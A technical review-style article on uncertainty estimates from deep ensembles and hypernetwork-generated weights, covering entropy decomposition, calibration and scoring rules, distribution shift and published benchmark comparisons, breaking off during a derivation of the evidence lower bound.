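# Uncertainty estimates from ensembles and hypernetwork-generated weights in deep networks, and how far they can be trusted in high-stakes use

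## What ensembles and hypernetworks compute, and how uncertainty is scored

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means estimating how likely each of a neural network's predictions is to be wrong. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples with known answers. A complete assignment of values to the weights is a *weight set*, and it determines the network's output for every possible input. Ordinary training produces a single weight set, while ensembles and hypernetworks each produce many. The hope is that the resulting predictions will agree on inputs where the training data determined the answer and differ on other inputs.

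Uncertainty estimates are of practical interest where a wrong answer can do serious harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a common arrangement in which a supervising component monitors the network's uncertainty on each input. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system discards the prediction and falls back on something safer. A self-driving car might stop at the roadside, and a diagnostic system might hand the image to a doctor. Passing a case to a person because the model's uncertainty is too high is called *referral*. The arrangement depends on uncertainty being high for the inputs the network is likely to get wrong.

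### Why one classifier's probability is not enough

A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", for example, produces a raw score for each class in its last layer. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 and 0 become 0.98 and 0.02. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that predictions given 0.98 are correct 98% of the time.

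Training partly ties a network's stated probabilities to the true ones, because the usual training loss is lowest, on average, when the two are equal. But as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this guarantee holds only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) report that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them, without a matching rise in accuracy on new examples. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the average confidence of a five-layer network of a 1998 design closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident.

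Much of this overconfidence is easy to correct. Guo and colleagues divided all the raw scores by one number, the "temperature", which they chose on held-out examples. For the 110-layer network, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class. Large networks are not always overconfident. When Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models four years later, several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated before any such correction.

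Even a corrected probability does not show why a prediction is uncertain. Suppose the classifier gives 60% to pneumonia. The image may be ambiguous, so that no amount of training would settle it, or the network may have seen too few images of this kind. The first kind of uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity that would remain even if the true relation were known. The second is *epistemic* and comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Weiss and Tonella illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. One image could be a 1 or a 4, and nobody can tell which the writer meant. Another shows the Roman numeral IV, whose label is clearly 4, but a network trained without Roman numerals has no basis for predicting that label. A single network's output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the framework of *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*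 (2021), a single network has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction, because its predicted distribution is treated as exactly known.

### Many weight sets in place of one

Many sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well. Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) observe in *Bayesian Hypernetworks* that likely weight sets can give "highly confident but contradictory predictions" on the same input. Keeping only one set discards the information that they disagree.

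Bayesian statistics has a standard way of keeping it. One starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution p(θ) over weight sets θ before seeing any data, and updates it with the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over weight sets that the prior and the data together imply. The ideal prediction for an input x would average the predictions of all possible weight sets, weighting each by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average for a network of useful size, because it requires integrating over every parameter at once. The prior is also hard to choose because, as Weiss and Tonella note, individual weights have little practical meaning, so a developer has hardly any basis for preferring one distribution over another.

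What people do in practice is take a modest number M of weight sets and give each an equal vote:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θ_m)

Here y is the label, and the sum runs over m = 1 to M. Each network whose prediction is averaged is a *member*, and the members together form an *ensemble*. If three members give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the ensemble gives 0.7. The formula is the same however the members were produced.

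The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network design several times from different random starting weights. This is a *deep ensemble*, the method Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend five members by default and train each on the whole data set, so the members differ only because of their random starting weights and the random order of the examples. They present the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and its members are not draws from the posterior in any strict sense.

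The other way is to train a network that produces weight sets. This *hypernetwork* outputs some or all of the weights of a *primary network*, which makes the prediction. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) named the idea in *HyperNetworks*, though *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces it back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992, in which a "slow" network learned to change the weights of a "fast" one. Ha and colleagues wanted a looser form of weight sharing between layers, not uncertainty estimates, and they got respectable results on image recognition with fewer learnable parameters.

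Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning*, distinguish hypernetworks by whether their input is a description of the task, the data themselves, or random noise, and they identify noise as the input suited to estimating uncertainty. In each training step with noise, the program draws a random vector z, and the hypernetwork h, with its own parameters φ, turns z into a weight set θ = h(z; φ). The primary network makes its predictions with θ, and the loss compares them with the known answers. The correction then passes back through the primary network into the hypernetwork, and only φ changes. After training, each new z gives a new weight set, so M draws give M members for the average above. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes such a network as generating a distribution over weights, whereas an ordinary network has fixed values.

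In Krueger and colleagues' version, training also pushes that distribution towards the posterior. To limit the hypernetwork's size, they had it generate only one scaling factor for each unit of the primary network and learned the remaining weights in the usual way. A noise-fed hypernetwork can also learn to ignore its noise and return nearly the same weights every time. This is called *collapse*, where the members lose their differences and behave like a single network.

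### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Given several members, one can measure how uncertain the average is and how much of that comes from the members' differences. The usual measure is entropy. For a distribution with probabilities p_k it is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and a certain prediction has none. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

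total entropy = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split for deep learning in 2018. For an ensemble, the mutual information is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets it as how much learning the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is one measure of *disagreement*, the spread of the members' predictions on one input.

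Most authors interpret the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. They reason that fixing a weight set removes uncertainty about the weights, so the remaining entropy must come from the outcome itself. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes whether the two quantities measure these kinds of uncertainty.

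Three small examples illustrate the split. Each has two members and two classes, and the entries are the percentages for class A and class B.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 (wrong) | 99/1 (wrong) | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

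If both members give 50/50, as with the scrawl that could be a 1 or a 4, their average is 50/50. The average is the same if one gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous input from disagreement between the members. Splitting the average's 1 bit of entropy into the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement separates the two cases. In the second case, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits come from their disagreement.

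In the bottom row the true answer is B, but both members put 99% on A. The disagreement is zero and the total is 0.08 bits, the same as if A were correct. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that all members make together and that disagreement cannot reveal. Referral also fails, unless the threshold is so low that it also refers every case on which the members are confidently right. Adding a hundred more members with the same output would not change any number in the row. There is reason to expect such errors, because the members usually share a design and training data. Krueger and colleagues stress that a distribution over the weights of one kind of network does not capture doubt about whether that kind of network is the right model.

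When the output is a quantity instead of a class, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The total variance is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. Suppose two members predict braking distances of 40 and 60 metres, each with a variance of 25. The average prediction is 50 metres and the total variance is 125, of which 25 comes from the members' own variances and 100 from the difference between their predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the variance of the means roughly tracks mutual information when each member's distribution is close to a bell curve of about constant width. The variance of the class probabilities is also a common measure of disagreement. It is 0.24 in the 99/1 against 1/99 case and zero in the other two.

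The uncertainty labels in this literature need checking against the formulas. *Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026), which describes a hypernetwork for connected vehicles, uses the entropy of the averaged prediction as its aleatoric uncertainty, but in the usual split that entropy is the total uncertainty. When one member predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, this formula would attribute the full 1 bit to noise in the data, although each member's own prediction has almost no entropy.

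### How to score an uncertainty estimate

A photograph comes with a true label but not a true probability, so uncertainty can only be scored indirectly.

The oldest standard is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. It groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions.

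| Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. The model is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the bottom one, and the ECE treats both kinds of error the same way.

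ECE can miss errors in confidence that cancel out within a group. If a model is 80% confident on a group of patients, and is right on all the young ones and on 60% of an equal number of old ones, the group shows no gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. Minderer and colleagues explain that grouping biases the estimate downwards, while having few examples in each group biases it upwards. In one family of image models, they found that models with higher classification error could have either higher or lower ECE, depending on the number of groups.

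Two other scores compare each prediction with the outcome, without any grouping. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, but not everyone does, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is also the usual training loss for classifiers, is the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. Lower is better for both. They differ most on confident mistakes. With two classes and natural logarithms, a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and an NLL of 4.6. At 99.9% confidence, the Brier score is only slightly higher, just under 1, while the NLL rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit.

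Brier score and NLL are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, so it can favor a useless model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease. One model gives every patient a 10% chance of having it. This model cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones, but its ECE is zero because its top answer is always "healthy" at 90% confidence and it is right 90% of the time. A second model answers every scan at 99% confidence and gets 970 right, for an ECE of 0.02. Lower is better on all three measures, so the first model has the better ECE, but the second has the better Brier score (0.03 against 0.09) and NLL (0.15 against 0.33).

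Published results also show that the scores can rank methods differently. Jagtap and colleagues tested their hypernetwork on a task in which several vehicles combine camera images into an overhead map of the traffic. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units on each prediction pass, so every pass uses a slightly different network. The hypernetwork had the best ECE, 0.0140 against 0.0168 for dropout at a rate of 0.1. But dropout at that rate did better on Brier score, 0.142 against 0.162, and on NLL, 0.463 against 0.505. It is fair to call the hypernetwork well calibrated by ECE, but the Brier score and NLL do not support calling its probabilities better overall.

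Detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data is a separate task, usually scored by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, dividing them all by ten does not change it, and a detector can score 1 even if its uncertainties are meaningless as probabilities.

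Doing well at one uncertainty task does not guarantee doing well at another. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at separating ImageNet photographs from very different images, such as close-ups of textures. The first test used total uncertainty and the second used epistemic uncertainty, which is itself a reason not to generalize from one to the other.

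### When the inputs change

All of these scores describe a model on a particular set of inputs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a hospital with an older scanner and older patients adopts an X-ray classifier from a hospital in another city. The disease is the same, but the images differ in contrast and in what else they show, so calibration at the first hospital doesn't guarantee calibration at the second. If the classifier gives 90% confidence to 200 of the new scans and gets 140 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.20, whatever it was before. For driving, Weiss and Tonella point to weather and light conditions, which no training set covers exhaustively, and to the crash of a self-driving car that failed to recognise an overturned truck.

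Both examples have a right answer to check the model's probabilities against, but some inputs have no right answer among the options. If a digit classifier is given a photograph of a shoe, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly, 10% to each digit, for an entropy of 3.3 bits. The high entropy is a useful warning, but calibration doesn't apply because no digit is correct, so there is no frequency of correct answers to compare with the 10%. High entropy can even accompany poor calibration. A model that drops to 55% confidence on every rain-blurred road sign, but still reads 90% of them correctly, is underconfident by 35 percentage points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore test calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar data separately.

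Researchers agree on how to compute the spread between members but disagree about what it means. Advocates of deep ensembles hold that independent training leads members to different solutions whose predictions diverge where data are sparse, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported estimates as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks. Advocates of hypernetworks want more weight sets than it is practical to train separately, and Krueger and colleagues add that a generator can represent a posterior with several distinct peaks. Sceptics doubt that disagreement measures ignorance at all, since it depends on how the members were produced as well as on what the data leave undetermined. More empirical disputes concern whether weight sets produced with little compute remain diverse, whether calibration holds when the data shift, and whether the spread shrinks as networks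 grow, which the subtitle of *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* calls "epistemic uncertainty collapse". Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker can make the members agree on a wrong answer, and whether acting on the estimates leads to better decisions by doctors and drivers or fewer system failures.

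## The case for training several networks independently

Advocates of deep ensembles argue that anyone who can train one network can train five, with almost no new code or tuning, and get better probabilities by averaging their predictions. They also argue that separately trained networks differ in a useful way, because each run produces a different explanation of the same data. The practical claim dates from the method's introduction, but most of the evidence for the theoretical one came three years later, from researchers studying why the method worked so well.

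### The recipe

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues starts with the loss, which has to be a proper scoring rule. Classifiers trained on the NLL already meet this condition. Regression networks usually don't. They output a single number and minimise its squared error, so they give no indication of how far off the number may be. In the recipe, a regression network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and it minimises the NLL of a bell curve with that mean and variance:

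loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

Predicting a larger variance makes the second term smaller, so errors add less to the loss, but it also makes the first term larger. If the typical (root-mean-square) error on some kind of input is 3, the loss is lowest when the network predicts a variance of 9 there.

The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Draw separate random starting weights for each of the M networks.
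2. Train every network on the whole data set, each with its own random ordering of the examples. The networks exchange no information, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
3. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each example, compute whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, move every value by 1% of its range in that direction, and train on the altered example too, with its original label. This discourages the network from changing its answer abruptly near a training example.
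4. To make a prediction, run the input through all M networks and average their distributions.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Drawing N examples with replacement from a dataset of N yields only about 63% of the distinct examples. Decision trees may need resampling to make them differ, but neural networks already differ because of their random starting weights, and they perform worse with less data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried resampling, their results got worse.

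For regression, the average of several bell curves can have several humps, so the recipe replaces it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μ_m

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ\*²

If five members have means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a variance of 1, the combined mean is 10. The squares of the means average 102, so the combined variance is 1 + 102 − 100 = 3. The members' own variance contributes 1 and the variance of their means contributes 2. The 80% interval runs from about 7.8 to 12.2. Using only the variance of the means would give a narrower interval, from 8.2 to 11.8.

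### The original experiments

That difference can be much larger on real data. A common shortcut at the time was to train several ordinary regression networks on squared error and treat the variance of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on the task of predicting songs' release years from audio features. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true years. This would be expected if audio features only weakly predict the year, because the networks' predictions can agree closely even when none of them is precise. Networks that also learned a variance were well calibrated on the same data.

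On Boston house prices, five networks had an NLL of 17.28 when their disagreement was the only measure of uncertainty. One network with a learned variance had an NLL of 2.55, and five such networks had 2.41. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss used to learn the variance, and a smaller part came from the ensemble.

The main regression test used small networks with one hidden layer on ten data sets. Five-member ensembles had a lower NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. On the energy data set, the ensemble scored 1.38 and dropout 1.99. But the ensemble's typical error in the predicted value was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which optimises the whole distribution, not just its mean. They took the dropout figures from the earlier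 paper on that method instead of rerunning it.

The classification results favoured ensembles more clearly. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), ensembles beat dropout on accuracy, NLL and Brier score at every ensemble size. Adversarial training helped on MNIST, but on SVHN its small benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and it made no significant difference on the regression data sets. Later work on deep ensembles often omits adversarial training.

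In the test closest to high-stakes use, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them letters of the alphabet. As they added members, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than dropout's, and dropout still gave some letters almost full confidence. They then mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, much as a referral system would. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher. Although the ensemble did better overall, its members agreed most strongly on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An input from outside the training classes can still resemble one of them so closely that the members make the same error.

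### Why separate runs give different answers

By 2019, several comparisons, including one by Ovadia and colleagues that year, had found that deep ensembles outperformed approximate Bayesian networks, especially on shifted data. This was puzzling because the Bayesian methods had the better theoretical motivation. In *Deep Ensembles* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan proposed an explanation based on the *loss landscape*.

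In a loss landscape, every possible set of weights is a location, and its training loss is the height of the ground there. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low region, or *basin*. A network has so many weights that its landscape contains many basins, and runs with different starting points end up in different ones. On a straight line between the solutions from two runs, the loss rises and then falls. Earlier researchers had found curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays low, but Fort and colleagues confirmed that the predictions still change along these paths.

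Two networks whose weights are far apart do not necessarily behave differently. Swapping two hidden units and all their connections, for example, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions. They trained three image classifiers of increasing strength on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured how often two networks chose different labels for the same image. Less accurate networks disagree more often just because they make more mistakes, so the researchers divided the disagreement rate by the error rate.

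One study compared separate training runs with several ways of getting many networks from a single run. One method saved copies of the network during training. Others started from the finished network and applied dropout, moved the weights in random directions, or drew new weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights late in training. The networks from a single run could have quite different weights and still make similar predictions. Separate runs combined accuracy and variety better than any method that stayed near one solution, and their advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks. They also produced more variety than a sampling method designed to jump between basins of low loss within one run.

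The difference was largest on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, tested them on house numbers from SVHN, and measured how far five networks from each source diverged. Their measure is proportional to the mutual information.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
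| Copies saved during one run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Bell curve with independent weights | 0.034 |

Approximate Bayesian networks usually model each weight with an independent bell curve. Here, networks sampled from those curves disagreed less than a tenth as much as separately trained networks did. If the sampled networks are nearly identical, averaging them does little to reduce overconfidence, which would explain why ensembles of separately trained networks did better on shifted data.

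Fort and colleagues also examined the two sources of randomness in training separately. Different starting weights and different data orders each made the networks more varied, and the starting weights had the larger effect.

The mistakes of separately trained networks are still far from independent. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and their errors are unrelated. Exactly one will be wrong on 18% of images and both will be wrong on 1%, usually with different labels, so they will disagree on about 18.9% of images. Fort and colleagues derived this ceiling on disagreement for any pair of accuracies and found that networks from real runs disagreed less. Even in the most varied kind of ensemble they tested, mistakes coincided more often than chance would produce.

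### The Bayesian reading

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian, following an older argument that Bayesian averaging and ensembling serve different purposes. Bayesian averaging assumes that one set of weights is correct and spreads probability over several sets only until the data identify it. An ensemble combines several models into a richer one, which could help when no single model is right.

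Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian inference. The members share one design and one data set, and each is trained to find a single good weight set. As more data leave fewer weight sets plausible, the members should converge, as a posterior does. On this reading, ordinary training is a crude Bayesian approximation that puts all the posterior probability on one weight set, and a deep ensemble improves on it by using several weight sets from different loss basins.

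The standard objection is that the ensemble members are not samples from the posterior. Training minimizes the loss, and nothing ensures that it reaches each basin with the probability the posterior assigns to that basin. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists this as a limitation and notes that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

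Wilson and Izmailov reply that posterior draws are only a means of estimating what users need, the average prediction over all plausible weight sets. A few well-chosen points can estimate that average better than a few random ones. If two weight sets are both highly probable but give nearly the same predictions, the second adds almost nothing. A method that samples faithfully from one basin mostly produces such near-duplicates, while each independent training run is likely to add a function the average does not yet include.

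Even when ensemble members reach different basins, weighting them equally can distort the average. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and its networks predict a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, while another holds 10% and its networks predict 80%. The correct Bayesian average is 26%. An ensemble with one member in each basin would predict 50%, which is less accurate than the 20% from a method that stayed in the first basin. If the two basins were equally probable, the ensemble would be exactly right and the single-basin method would be off by 30 percentage points. How well separate runs approximate the posterior average therefore depends on the loss landscape and has to be tested.

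Wilson and Izmailov tested their view on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for a near-exact reference answer. They computed this reference by combining 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that draws weight sets from the posterior itself. They compared it with an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and with *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, here an independent bell curve for each weight. In the gaps between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty was close to the reference, while the variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution barely helped. This is good evidence for their view, though it comes from a toy problem.

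Two later developments narrow the theoretical gap. According to the review, Wild and colleagues (2023) linked deep ensembles to variational inference more rigorously, and Pearce and colleagues (2020) developed a variant that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, so that the ensemble approximates the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a bell curve around each separately trained solution and draws 20 networks from each curve. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, it had a clearly lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. This supports their emphasis on many basins, but it also means that using one network per basin misses some useful variation.

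### A 2026 comparison

The early experiments used small networks, so their rankings need checking against newer results. The *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues compares 23 methods, with three training runs of each. The table below shows results for four of them, and a fifth row applies a different uncertainty measure to the same trained ensemble. "Withholding" is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the system withholds more of its least certain answers. The other columns are AUROCs for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which are either similar to the training classes or very different from them.

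| Method | ImageNet: withholding | ImageNet: similar | ImageNet: very different | CIFAR-10: withholding | CIFAR-10: similar | CIFAR-10: very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
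| Same members, range of probabilities | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The deep ensemble beats the single network, dropout and the variational network in every column. On CIFAR-10, dropout and the variational network do worse than the single network. When the networks can withhold answers, the ensemble is less than one percentage point more accurate than the single network on either data set.

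The set-up probably affects these gaps. The ensembles had ten members, while dropout and the variational method each made 100 predictions per image from one trained network, so the ensembles used much more computation in training. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, and they used a dropout rate of 0.5. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that 0.5 did worse than 0.1 on digits, so a tuned dropout network might do better. The ensemble members started from different random weights on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. This removes the stronger of the two sources of variety that Fort and colleagues identified, so the ImageNet results are for a weaker version of the original ensemble method.

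The choice of measure matters as well as the choice of members. The method in the last row of the table takes the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives each class, considers every distribution within those limits, and uses the gap between the highest and lowest possible entropy as the epistemic uncertainty. It detects unfamiliar images better than mutual information in all four comparisons, with no further training. The members evidently carry information about unfamiliarity that the usual entropy split does not fully use.

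The deep ensemble does not always outperform methods that need only one network. On ImageNet, a single network with temperature scaling was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, scoring 0.788 against the ensemble's 0.783. Another method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, measures how unusual an image's internal features are compared with those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting images very different from the training images, scoring 0.935 against 0.928.

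Hofman and colleagues also tested *active learning*, in which the system repeatedly chooses unlabelled examples for people to label and then retrains on them. If disagreement marks what a model doesn't know, labelling the examples with the most disagreement should teach it efficiently. Ensembles did very well on CIFAR-10, but they kept most of their advantage when the system chose examples at random, because they were better classifiers. On the tabular data sets, selecting by total uncertainty consistently found more useful examples than selecting by epistemic uncertainty. So a good result for an ensemble can reflect the accuracy gained by averaging, and is not always evidence that its disagreement measures what it doesn't know.

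### Cost and ensemble size

An ensemble of M members needs M times the training computation, M times the storage and M passes through a network for each prediction. In the *probly* experiments, a single ImageNet model took about 3 hours to train, while the ensemble-based models took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, the times were half an hour and about 5 hours. Training the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

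Training is done once, but prediction takes computation for every input. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, give the example of a camera that identifies industrial parts on a conveyor belt, where predictions have to keep pace with the belt and the networks have to fit in the memory of a small device. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that an ensemble of last layers on a shared network ran faster on embedded hardware than either a full ensemble or dropout. Such substitutes save computation but give up some of the independence that justifies separate training runs. Wilson and Izmailov concede that single-basin methods may be preferable when methods are compared at equal computation, and a larger single network is another way to use the same amount of computation.

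The cost rises in proportion to the number of members, but the benefit does not. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured ensembles of one to ten members on ImageNet:

| Members | Error (%) | NLL | Brier score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Adding a second ensemble member provides roughly half of the total reduction in error, and the first five members provide 88% of it. The tenth lowers the error by only 0.05 percentage points.

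A short calculation explains why. Let p be the probability that a randomly trained member gives to some class, and let t be 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not. For the average p̄ of M separately trained members, the expected squared error is

E[(p̄ − t)²] = (E[p] − t)² + Var(p)/M

The first term is the error that would remain with infinitely many members. The second comes from random variation between training runs, and only this part shrinks as members are added. Five members remove 80% of it and ten remove 90%. The Brier score uses squared errors, so it should follow the same pattern. The formula 0.270 + 0.047/M matches the published ImageNet scores for all ten ensemble sizes to within 0.001. If the pattern continued, adding unlimited members would lower the score only from 0.275 to about 0.270.

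Disagreement also tends to be too low in small ensembles. With M members, the variance of the means is on average only (M − 1)/M of its value in an unlimited ensemble, which is half for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten. In the earlier example with means from 8 to 12, correcting for this would raise their variance from 2 to 2.5. The correction matters when the variance sets the width of an interval or is compared with a fixed referral threshold. It does not change how inputs rank by disagreement, although that ranking is noisy with only a few members.

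## The case for generating weight sets with a hypernetwork

In a deep ensemble, each additional member requires a full training run. Advocates of hypernetworks argue that one run is enough, because a trained generator can supply a hundred or a thousand members with little more computation than it takes to train one ordinary network. They also argue that a generator can represent a more complicated posterior than the independent bell curves that approximate Bayesian networks usually assume. The saving in training time is well supported for larger primary networks, but there is much less evidence that a more complicated distribution over weights gives better uncertainty estimates.

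### From random noise to a spread of predictions

A trained hypernetwork might turn a random number z into a weight w = 2 + 0.1z for a primary network that has only that weight and predicts w·x. Draws of −1, 0 and 1 give weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. At x = 1 the three resulting networks predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and at x = 10 they predict 19, 20 and 21. If the training data all lay near x = 1, the wider spread at x = 10 would be a reasonable warning that the network is extrapolating.

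This generator only shifts and stretches its noise, so w follows a bell curve. Krueger and colleagues point out that the usual variational method, with an independent bell curve for each weight, is a hypernetwork of this kind. A generator with hidden layers can bend the noise into other shapes, so the distribution can have several peaks and weights can vary together. This matters because one weight can often compensate for another. If a network multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

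The hypernetwork produces a new ensemble member in one pass, with no further training. Each member still needs its own pass through the primary network for every input, so the method reduces the computation needed for training but not for prediction.

### Training the generator towards the posterior

Krueger and colleagues want the distribution of generated weights, q(θ), to be close to the posterior. They can't measure the distance directly, because nobody can compute the posterior, but a standard identity offers a way round:

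log p(D) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + E_q[log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the expectation on the right reduces the divergence by the same amount. The expectation is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, because it cannot exceed log p(D).

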